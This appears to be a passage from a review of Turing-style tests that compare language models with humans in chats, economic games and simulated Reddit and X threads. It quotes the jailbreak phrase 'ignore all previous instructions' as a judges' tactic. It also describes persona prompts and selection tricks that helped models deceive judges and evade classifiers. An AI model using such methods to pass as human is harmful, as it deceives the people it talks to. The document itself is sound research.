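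The argument is partly right. Two people drawn at random must each win half the time on average, but one particular person could win 73% of their games against the rest. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate therefore proves that its conversations were unlike those of the average participant, which rules out indistinguishability from the participants as a group, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4.5 behaved in a way that no human would. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

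Later work on the transcripts makes it less plausible that GPT-4.5 was simply like an unusually convincing person. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), including Jones, gave software 557 pairs of conversations from the experiment and asked it to pick the conversation in each pair that had the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time. The original human judges had been right in 55% of the same pairs.

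The persona prompt made Claude and people less accurate, but GPTZero stayed about as accurate as before. Without a persona, Claude found the human in 96% of pairs and people did so in 69%. With one, Claude fell to 59% and people to 40%. GPTZero's result suggests that the text still contained signs of the machine, even though GPTZero hadn't chosen the questions. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was right only 47% of the time, so those signs were not just vocabulary. Hager and colleagues caution that the best software judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen those models' output in training. GPTZero was also right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which is not a language model, while Claude identified ELIZA every time.

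### One hidden partner or two

Many tests use a simpler two-party design, in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. The largest was *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), an online game run by the company AI21 Labs that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each chat lasted two minutes. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, which left time for four or five messages from each side. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's Jurassic-2. They had a wide range of personas and access to local news and weather, and some were instructed to leave if the other player was offensive.

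Players guessed correctly in 68% of games, recognising 73% of humans and 60% of bots. These figures imply that about six in ten games were with humans, so the average of the two recognition rates, 66.5%, is a fairer measure of how well players could tell humans from bots.

Some human players also made the task harder by pretending to be bots. Phrases like "As an AI language model" were among the most common in human messages. Jones and Bergen's human witnesses aimed to be recognised as human, which makes their test a cleaner comparison between a machine and a person.

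A judge with only one partner can also favour one answer, as happened in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2024), an earlier study by Jones and Bergen. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that judges called GPT-4 with its best prompt human in 49.7% of games, which is close to chance, but called real humans human in 66%. In the three-party design, the judge must call one witness human and the other a machine, so a tendency to answer "human" cannot affect the score.

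Direct comparison can also make the judge's job easier. Suppose that how human partners seem follows one bell curve for humans and another for machines, with averages one standard deviation apart. The best possible judge of a single partner will be right 69% of the time. A judge who sees one human and one machine and picks whichever seems more human will be right 76% of the time.

The design also has drawbacks. The judge must divide five minutes between two chats, so each witness answers fewer questions. The machine's score depends partly on the human witness, since a bored or evasive one is easier to beat.

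### What judges asked and what gave the machine away

In the three-party games, judges mostly made conversation. They asked about the witness's day or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in only 12% did they test knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined with questions about chess and arithmetic. (A game could fall into several categories, and GPT-4o did the sorting.)

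The most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried to override the model's prompt with a jailbreak such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. They also note that the unusual tactics may not have caused the better results, because people who think of them may be better judges anyway.

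Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27%), such as a typo, or conversational flow (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they looked at how a witness handled questions, such as whether it kept asking questions back, or when they decided a witness was human because it didn't know something. The persona prompt addressed both cues by telling the model to ask questions back only some of the time and not to pretend to know much.

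The game run by Jannai and colleagues provides much larger samples, though its players also chose their own tactics. Because it has separate recognition rates for humans and bots, researchers can distinguish tactics that helped players tell the two apart from tactics used by players who tended to answer "human".

| What the player did | Humans recognised | Bots recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
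| All games | 73% | 60% | 66.5% |
| Was very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 66.6% |
| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 67.6% |
| Used AI-like phrases | 80.5% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| Asked for things an AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 69.9% |

Polite players recognised far more humans than average, but only because they called nearly everyone human. The same was true of players who talked about social media trends, and almost any answer seems to have convinced them. Players who were rude or made forbidden requests tended to recognise both humans and bots better, but by only about three points. Vulgar bots misled players, who recognised only 52.1% of them. In chats where a player commented on spelling, players recognised just 54.7% of bots, probably because the prompts had told the bots to make mistakes and players took these as a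 human trait.

Finnish judges made a similar mistake three years later. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Segersven and Henttonen report that language had been the most reliable clue in older experiments, where people imitated members of other social groups. In this experiment, judges who relied on it were wrong more often than right, while those who looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, did slightly better than chance. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models seemed to work best, but judges asked them in only 24 of 178 exchanges, too few to be sure.

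The cues judges use also depend on the medium. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time overall and correctly identified 84% of the conversations with a machine.

### More time and better judges

Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games with 205 Prolific participants to test whether the five-minute limit explained the earlier result. Each game lasted 15 minutes, and the median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games and Llama in 56% of 151. They picked ELIZA in 17% of 95. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce the earlier result.

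The researchers are right that the extra time didn't enable judges to identify the human reliably, but it may still have helped. Llama and ELIZA appeared in both experiments. Among Prolific participants, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute experiment to 56% in the longer one, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but judges who talked for longer within the five-minute experiment also did better against Llama. If judges correct more of their labelling mistakes as a conversation goes on, their accuracy will rise towards 50% from below and may then exceed it.

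In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object to any time limit. In their laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, judges could talk to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, for as long as they liked. The judges took 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 identified the machine. The team also ran Turing's original game, with a man imitating a woman, and 16 of 37 judges were right. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's comparison, because it deceived 3% of judges while the men deceived 57%.

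The prompt is a more likely explanation than the time limit for why Temtsin and colleagues' model failed when models in other studies passed. They told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language in answers of up to two sentences, which is close to the opposite of the terse teenage persona Jones and Bergen used. Without a persona, even the newer GPT-4o lost 79% of its five-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other studies, but their own data give this little support. Judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games, and they were right in all four games that ended within five minutes.

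The Finnish games lasted even longer, from 30 to 100 minutes, but participants judged and answered at the same time and asked an average of only five questions each. They therefore had more time to think than Jones and Bergen's judges, but not much more contact with the agent. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours, which would also give a better idea of whether a model could keep up a long deception.

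None of these experiments put a strong model with a good persona in front of expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. In response to worries about untrained judges, Jones and Bergen point out that participants who reported knowing more about language models did no better, but self-reported knowledge is very different from practice at this task. Participants learned their results only after the last round, so they could not find out while judging that they had humans and machines the wrong way round. Online viewers of the pedestrian crowds did much better after seeing labelled examples and an earlier score. For conversation, Jones and Bergen propose giving judges practice with feedback, rewarding accuracy, and using experts in AI or psychology as judges.

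The closest test so far is a small experiment in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* by Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026). Seventeen people, 13 of them from computing, joined three-minute group chats with bots and then said who they thought was human. They were 72% accurate. However, the bots ran on small open models and gave themselves away in ways a non-expert could notice. Their messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which averaged about five words, and contained about half as many spelling mistakes.

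## Choices in economic games

Slang and missing full stops could mislead the judges in Jones and Bergen's conversations. In an economic game, each player produces only a choice, such as how much of $100 to give to a stranger, so writing style can't affect the result. *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of two language models with those of tens of thousands of people. GPT-4 passed the test, but partly by repeatedly making the most common human choice, whereas the choices of a group of people would vary.

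### The games and the players

The test used six standard games:

- In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with another, who has to accept the split.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $100 and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything.
- In the trust game, an investor passes some of $100 to a banker, the sum triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return.
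- In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earning money for each but losing everything if one of them hides a bomb.
- In the public goods game, each of four players decides how much of $20 to put into a common pot, which then pays every player half of the total.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players cooperate or defect in each of five rounds. They earn most as a pair if both cooperate, but either can earn more by defecting while the other cooperates.

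The human choices came from MobLab, a platform that teachers use to run economics experiments in class. Between 2015 and 2023, it recorded the choices of 88,595 people in 59 countries, most of them college and high school students.

In the preprint *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received the same instructions as the students and played each role at least 30 times, in separate sessions and for imaginary money. Unlike Jones and Bergen's best agents, which were given a persona and told to seem human, these models had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the test measured how human their ordinary behaviour was.

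### A judge that looks for typical choices

This test uses a formula instead of a human judge. Each round compares one random choice by the model with one by a human. If P_H(x) is the share of humans who choose x, the model wins when P_H is larger for its choice than for the human's, ties when the two are equal, and loses otherwise. Mei and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for each role. Two random humans are equally likely to win against each other, so a human would score 50% on average if a tie counts as half a win.

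| Role | GPT-4 wins | Tie | Human wins | GPT-4's score, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 83% |
| Bomb risk game | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 75% |
| Public goods game | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 74% |
| Trust game, banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 62% |
| Dictator game | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 56% |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 48% |
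| Trust game, investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 30% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 27% |
| Average | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% | 57% |

GPT-3.5 won 30% of comparisons on average and lost 45%, for a score of 42%. Mei and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed, and described GPT-4 as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human".

The average of 57% is fairly close to the 50% a human would score, but it combines scores as far apart as 83% and 27%, much as PARRY's pooled figure combined two very different versions. GPT-4 did worst in the prisoner's dilemma because it cooperated in the first round of 92% of its sessions, while only 45% of humans did. Defecting is the more common human choice, so an agent that cooperates can tie with a human in this test but never beat one. As an investor in the trust game, GPT-4 usually handed over about half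 of its money, whereas people tended towards one extreme or the other.

GPT-4 got its best result as the ultimatum proposer, where it offered $50 in every session. The tie rate implies that about 34% of humans made the same offer, and since GPT-4 never lost, no other offer was more common. But the chance that 30 random people would all offer $50 is less than one in a trillion, so anyone who saw all the offers together would know that they did not come from 30 different people.

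### An agent that always gives half

The scoring rule favours an agent that always makes the most common human choice over one that reproduces the full range of human choices. Suppose, for example, that 50% of humans give away half of their money, 30% give nothing and 20% give some other amount, while an agent always gives half. If the human in a comparison also gives half, the two tie. If the human does anything else, the agent wins, because half is the more common choice. With ties split evenly, the agent passes as human 75% of the time, while a perfect copy of the human population would do so only 50% of the time.

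The total variation distance between the agent and the humans is

TV = ½ (|0.5 − 1| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.2 − 0|) = 0.5

so a judge who knew both distributions would be right ½ + TV/2 = 75% of the time. This judge would answer "agent" whenever it saw half and "human" whenever it saw anything else, and so would recognise every agent and half of the humans.

Both figures are 75% because they follow the same formula. If a share p of humans make the most common choice and an agent always makes it, the agent's score and the best judge's accuracy are both 1 − p/2. When human choices are more varied, p is smaller, so the agent scores higher under this rule and an informed judge can detect it more easily. For GPT-4 as the ultimatum proposer, p is about 0.34. A judge who knew that GPT-4 always offered $50 would be right 83% of the time, which is also GPT-4's score.

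Mei and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that an agent which always plays the most common human move always wins or ties in their test, but would always lose if the judge also knew how the AI behaves. Strictly, it would still tie when the human made the same move. They preferred their own rule because Turing's interrogator had no such knowledge. That rule is reasonable for a judge who meets an unfamiliar agent once, but it suits a check on a simulation less well, because the researcher can run the agent as often as they like and see exactly how it behaves.

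The rule would also be a bad target for building better agents. No choice can score higher than the most common one, so an agent tuned to maximise its score would make the same choice every time. Li and colleagues had found much the same with robots, where the model that minimised squared error drove at a constant speed.

### Seeing more than one choice

The judge becomes more accurate if it sees five choices by the same player before deciding. If each human choice is an independent draw from the distribution above, a human gives half all five times with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A judge that answers "agent" only when the player gives half every time is right for every agent and for 31 out of 32 humans, so its accuracy rises from 75% to about 98%. The agent's score under Mei and colleagues' rule would also rise to 98%, because giving half five times is the most common human sequence.

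Real people are unlikely to choose independently each time. At the other extreme, half of the population might always give half. A judge would then learn nothing after the first choice and stay at 75%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the MobLab data can't be used to determine where because they mostly contain one choice per person.

Mei and colleagues also use this gap in the data to defend the models. The human data vary because different people answered, while GPT-4's data vary because one model was asked repeatedly. A single person asked 30 times might be just as consistent as GPT-4, so they argue that the difference between the two distributions is not informative in itself.

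The argument works if the model stands for one person. If a researcher runs it 1,000 times to stand for 1,000 people, a judge can look at one choice from each of five players instead of five choices from one player. The choices of five randomly selected people are independent, however consistent each person is, so the judge is again right 98% of the time. An agent that can pass as a typical individual may therefore be very easy to detect when a researcher runs several copies of it.

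### Newer models, same rule

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, a supplement by several of the same researchers, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) added a population-level comparison to the original test. They collected 50 choices per role from models by five companies, scored them by the original rule, and measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's choices and those of humans. The two methods gave different results. Llama 3.1 405B won 46% of its comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 30%, yet both were about 22 away from the human distribution. The closest model, at 17, was a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, probably because its choices were more varied than those of its successors. Xie and colleagues concluded that none of the models came close to reproducing the human distribution.

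A different team, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), repeated the test in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collecting 100 choices per role from each of four models. GPT-4o passed in every game, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model each failed in one, and Llama 3.1 8B failed in two. The team took this as a sign that more advanced models can behave like humans while less capable ones fall short.

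The evidence for this is weak. The team used only the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games, leaving out the two games in which GPT-4 had done worst. Their pass mark was also low. A model passed if its choice was at least as likely as the human's in more than half of the comparisons. Because ties counted fully in its favour, a model could pass while losing more comparisons than it won. In Mei and colleagues' data, one random human compared with another would score about 60% on this measure.

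The ranking is almost reversed when the models are ordered by how much their choices varied. Wang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each player's choices as a fraction of the available range and averaged it over the roles. It was 0.231 for humans, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. This does not make Llama a good simulation, because its choices could vary in the wrong way. But GPT-4o is clearly a poor one, even though it passed. As the ultimatum responder, it was willing to accept $1 in all 100 sessions, an answer that fewer than a fifth of humans give.

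### Can the variety be restored?

One obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, tried this with a later version of GPT-4 and compared its offers with 1,000 human ultimatum game offers from MobLab. At every temperature, almost all agents offered an even split. When the researchers put ten human offers in the prompt, the agents almost always offered 50 or 40 out of 100. When they added a reason to each example and asked the agents to explain their own offers, the peak at 50 disappeared and a new one appeared at 40 in most settings. The prompts changed which offers were most common but did not reproduce the range of human offers.

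Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, has come closer to reproducing human choices. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used a less famous game that the models were unlikely to have memorised. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The typical answer among 108 people was 17. Most of the eight models chose 19 or 20, and each model's distribution of answers over 1,000 sessions differed significantly from the human one. The team then tried several ways to close the gap, but only a GPT-4o fine-tuned on human answers matched people's choices, and the team thinks it had merely copied the data they gave it.

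Simulated agents' choices can vary as much as people's, but for a different reason. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested 360 combinations of settings for one family of models, Qwen 2.5, against whole distributions of human play. A higher temperature widened the spread of choices. People's choices vary because they think a different number of steps ahead, but on Teo's account a higher temperature only scatters a model's choices around a single level of reasoning. The difference showed over ten rounds of a public goods game. Human contributions started near half of the money and fell, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose, whatever the size of the model.

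In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to rerun an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. Of nine models, the team chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average level of cooperation was closest to the human one, so the match in averages is partly due to selection.

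Cooperation fell after the opening rounds and then levelled off among both the humans and the Llama agents. On a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, humans cooperated 37% of the time on average and agents 29%. The standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for humans and 7 for agents, so far fewer agents than humans almost always or almost never cooperated. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the two standard deviations were close (15 points against 16).

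Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the humans with hypothetical players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate. On the second network, these random players matched the human distribution of individual cooperation rates better than Llama did (a Wasserstein distance of 0.074 against 0.091), though they had the advantage of being given the human average. Llama did better than the random players on that network when the neighbours changed every round.

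After defecting, agents on the grid responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some statistics closer to the human ones but did not correct this difference.

Some models also fail to adjust their offers when the rules of a game change. Human proposers usually offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game because the responder can reject a low offer, but GPT-4 offered $50 in both. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game. Many of the models in these studies are old or small by current standards, but *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that the differences between human and model play have persisted across model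 generations and prompts.

### When a typical player is enough

Some uses need only one plausible player. A student practising negotiation, for example, needs an opponent who behaves like an ordinary person, and every student can have the same one. Wang and colleagues recommend treating a model without a persona as a representative individual. Mei and colleagues never claimed to have simulated a population, and they see the models' generosity and consistency as useful in negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving. A University of Michigan interview about the study describes the model's narrow range of preferences as a limitation for product design, policymaking and education, where the diversity of human preferences matters.

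Even a researcher who wants only an average has to be careful, because the most common choice can be far from it. Human dictators in the MobLab data gave away $25.68 on average, and GPT-4 gave $50. A charity that used GPT-4 to forecast donations would expect almost twice as much as it received. Simulated bargaining would also fail too rarely. By Mei and colleagues' figures, human responders would accept about 69% of offers from human proposers but 92% of GPT-4's, so a simulation with GPT-4 as the proposer would have only about a quarter as many failed deals.

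Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching averages may be enough to forecast a total under conditions close to those already tested. They think predicting how people will respond to a new incentive also requires the right mix of individuals and the right decision rules. For example, their grid simulation contained so few people who hardly ever cooperate that a policy aimed at them could look useless.

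## Simulated discussions on social media

Researchers simulate social media partly to try out changes they could not safely test on real users, such as a new ranking algorithm or moderation rule. The agents write posts and replies, which are harder to compare with human behaviour than offers in a bargaining game. In one 2025 study, human readers who saw a real Reddit discussion beside a generated one picked out the real one 61% of the time. In another that year, a classifier that judged single replies was right at least 85% of the time when models wrote from a description of the user. Its accuracy was still 70–80% after the researchers tried several ways of making the replies more human.

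### Real threads beside generated ones

In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) built a tool for people planning a new subreddit (a Reddit forum). The designer describes the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten example members. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, expands these into 1,000 personas and writes their posts and replies, including those of trolls. The designer can then change a rule and see how the simulated members respond. Park and colleagues wanted to show designers a range of possible outcomes, not predict the actual one.

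To test whether the conversations were believable, Park and colleagues recreated 50 subreddits that had opened after GPT-3's release. Participants saw a human and a generated conversation from each forum and mistook the generated one for the real one 41% of the time. Park and colleagues describe the human conversations as real, but Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) say in *The Collective Turing Test* that paid online workers wrote the human comments for this comparison. If so, participants were comparing GPT-3 with people hired to imitate Reddit users, and those hired writers may not write like people arguing about something they care about.

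Bouleimen and colleagues used real Reddit threads instead. They chose 16 posts from December 2023, on topics such as food, sport and relationships. They kept the structure of each discussion, including who answered whom and how many words each comment had, but had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace the text. A fresh copy of the model wrote each comment after reading the post and the comments generated so far. Both versions of a thread had the same invented usernames and profile pictures, so only the wording differed. This made the comparison fair, but the models did not have to decide when to post or whom to answer. Researchers check those decisions separately with network statistics.

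The team recruited participants through Prolific and kept 203 who passed the attention checks. Most judged six pairs, each from a different post. A technical fault left out the two posts about films. Across 1,205 judgements, participants identified the human thread 61% of the time overall, 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama. Treating the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 64% for the overall figure and 52% to 60% for Llama. Both intervals are above the 50% expected from guessing, so participants could detect a difference, even with Llama, though the difference was not large.

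Bouleimen and colleagues showed participants the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of a discussion. They expected longer threads to be easier to judge but found no steady effect of length (p = 0.36). Only threads of eight comments were significantly easier than single comments. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that a typical participant would be right about Llama 49% of the time with one comment, 66% with eight and 55% with sixteen. The figures for GPT-4o are 60%, 75% and 66%.

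The researchers suggest that judges did worse on the longest threads either because of fatigue or because long threads contain enough natural-sounding variety to make the machine harder to spot. Fatigue is the more plausible explanation, because the sixteen-comment threads included everything in the eight-comment ones, so a judge could have ignored the second half and done equally well. The drop may also be partly due to chance, as the researchers did not test the difference between eight comments and sixteen.

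### What the readers noticed

After the last pair, participants explained how they had recognised the generated threads. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. About 82% of them mentioned style, such as a lack of sarcasm, excessive politeness or prose that was too polished. About half mentioned content, most often complaining that the commenters lacked personality and agreed with one another too much (19%), explained too much (16%) or offered no real personal opinions (12%).

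The researchers considered these 58 participants the most reliable informants, but the 58 may not have been better judges than the rest. If every participant had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 50 of the 203 would get at least five out of six by luck. The cues are therefore a reasonable list of what people look for, but weaker evidence that looking for them helps.

Some of the cues are surprising given the prompt. Bouleimen and colleagues call it minimal because it assigned no personas, but it contained about a dozen instructions on how Reddit users write. The models had to include typos, often leave out the final full stop, rarely use emojis and avoid explicitly agreeing with others. They also had a target word count for every comment. Readers still complained of too much agreement, and 14% of the high scorers mentioned length, usually because the generated comments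 seemed too long. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models conveyed less information than people did in the same number of words.

*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) reports that GPT-4, when impersonating Reddit users discussing the 2016 American presidential election, wrote realistic comments but produced consensus more easily than dissent. Too much agreement is a serious fault in a simulation of political argument, because a researcher using such agents to test a remedy for polarization might start with too little polarization.

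### Why fooling 30% of judges is not enough

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that participants were wrong 39% of the time, more than the 30% "traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test". The 30% figure comes from Turing's 1950 forecast about judges who could ask questions.

A judge with a 30% error rate is right 70% of the time, and so has clearly found a difference. In the live chats run by Jones and Bergen, even ELIZA fooled 23% of judges, which is fairly close to the 30% threshold.

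Careless judges also help an agent to reach 30%. Suppose that 60% of participants click at random and the other 40% are always right. The random clickers are wrong half the time, so 30% of all answers are wrong, even though everyone who read the text could tell which was human. Bouleimen and colleagues worried about inattentive reading, so besides the attention checks, they asked participants to write their own comment on each post to keep them involved.

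An equivalence margin is a better criterion, and with a margin of five points, neither model would pass.

### A trained classifier as the judge

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, replaced the human readers with software. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, had 70 billion. Each model read a real post and wrote a one-sentence reply imitating a particular user. The users came from X, a political forum on Reddit, and Bluesky. Each Bluesky "user" was a cluster of similar accounts.

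The judge was based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 for analysing text. BERT splits a reply into words and word fragments and represents each as a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list according to the surrounding words, so that "sick" gets different numbers in "sick leave" and "sick guitar solo". A final layer uses the result to estimate the probability that a machine wrote the reply.

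To train this judge, Pagan and colleagues mixed a model's replies with an equal number of human ones and labelled each as human or machine-written. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the classifier's internal numbers to reduce its labelling errors. The classifier then labels replies that were not in the training set, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Chance accuracy is 50%, because half the replies are human. The team ran the procedure three times with different random settings and averaged the results.

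This judge has an advantage over ordinary readers because it has learned from labelled examples of the agents' writing. Mei and colleagues chose not to use this kind of judge in their economic games.

GPT-4o composed a persona from each user's earlier replies, and the models wrote new replies from that persona. The classifier told these from human replies with at least 85% accuracy for every model on every platform. By the formula for the best possible judge, this means the total variation distance between human and generated replies is at least 0.7. Pagan and colleagues tried several ways of making the replies harder to detect.

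| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding a persona to a basic prompt | Little change, sometimes slightly higher |
| Adding ten of the user's earlier replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
| Adding related posts by the same user | About 2 to 10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning the model on human replies | Mixed, sometimes much higher |
| Generating 20 replies and keeping the most human-looking | Usually 5 to 10 points lower |

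The best combinations reduced the classifier's accuracy to 70–80%. The persona result matters most for existing simulations, many of which rely on personas to make agents realistic. Ten examples of a person's writing helped the models more than a description of how that person writes.

Using a larger model did not help either, as Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than the best small models. The hardest to detect were mostly base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. Pagan and colleagues suggest that assistant training gives a model regular patterns of style that a classifier can learn.

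The set-up may explain part of the classifier's success. The models had to write one sentence, while Pagan and colleagues sampled human replies at random and do not report matching them for length. A classifier could use that difference without detecting anything about how the models express themselves. Word count was among the most useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit. Bouleimen and colleagues had removed this clue by giving the models a word count for every comment.

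Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier, a random forest, to find out which features separated the two kinds of text. It used measurements that people can interpret, such as word length, punctuation, emojis and emotional tone. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about a reply. With persona prompts, toxicity, a software rating of how abusive a reply is, was one of the best clues on all three platforms. Hashtags and emojis also helped on X. After the improvements, hashtags and emojis mattered less and average word length became the best clue, while toxicity remained important on X and Reddit.

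The researchers also counted words from 194 categories, such as optimism, politics and aggression, and compared the human and generated totals. This population-level comparison did not always agree with the classifier's results. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, a Swiss model, were among the hardest models to detect when given a persona prompt, but also among those that differed from humans in the most categories.

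### Sounding human and saying what the human said

A reply can sound human without being anything like what the user wrote. Pagan and colleagues therefore compared each generated reply with the user's real reply to the same post. A second piece of software turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For two such lists, a and b, the cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

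where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, as they roughly are for unrelated texts.

For each post, the best-performing set-up produced 20 candidate replies, and the researchers used two methods to select one. The first chose the reply that a random forest rated most likely to be human, and the second chose the reply closest in meaning to the real one. The table gives the median similarity to the real reply.

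| Platform | Persona prompt, no selection | Most human-looking of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The most human-looking replies were less similar to the real human replies than those from a simple persona prompt. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching the human's meaning are competing goals for current models.

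Their data support a weaker conclusion, because nearly all of the loss in similarity came from the changes to prompts and training. Those changes had already lowered the median similarity to 0.16 on X and 0.20 on Reddit before any selection, and choosing the most human-looking reply left it almost unchanged. Choosing the reply closest in meaning did not generally make detection easier either. From each batch of 20 replies, the two methods picked the same one 5–10% of the time, while unrelated methods would agree 5% of the time. If human-sounding replies tended to be further from the user's meaning, the two methods would agree less often, so the two qualities seem roughly independent within a batch.

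The similarity measure could also explain some of the loss. Suppose somebody posts about a tax bill and a user replies "here we go again". One model writes a neat sentence about taxes, which shares a subject with most other replies to the post. Another model imitates the user's offhand style and writes "lol sure". The second reply sounds more like the user but may get a lower similarity score, even if it expresses the same attitude.

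It is also unclear how high the similarity should be. Two real people would rarely give the same reply to a post, and one person might reply differently on another day. A median of 0.2 would be less worrying if two human replies typically scored 0.25 than if they scored 0.6. The models can get closer to the real reply if researchers pick the closest of 20 generated replies, but a researcher simulating a new discussion has no real reply to compare them with.

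A fine-tuning experiment suggests that form and content can improve together. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on replies by very active X users in political discussions. Before fine-tuning, the model's English replies were on average 32% longer than the real ones, even when it had examples to follow. Afterwards, they were 8% shorter. Overlap with the wording of the real replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 to 0.24 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.02 in German, for which there was far less data. The researchers did not report whether a classifier could detect the replies, so the result doesn't rule out a trade-off with detectability.

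### Why readers miss what a classifier finds

The results for human readers and for the classifier are compatible, since the readers were right only 61% of the time and a better judge could score higher. But the difference between 61% and the classifier's 85% does not show how much better the classifier is, because the studies also used different models, prompts and lengths of text.

Bouleimen and colleagues' readers also had an easier task than the classifier, because they could compare a human thread with a generated one, while the classifier saw one short reply at a time. By the same bell-curve reasoning as for chats with one or two partners, a judge who is right about 70–80% of single texts would be right about 77–88% of pairs.

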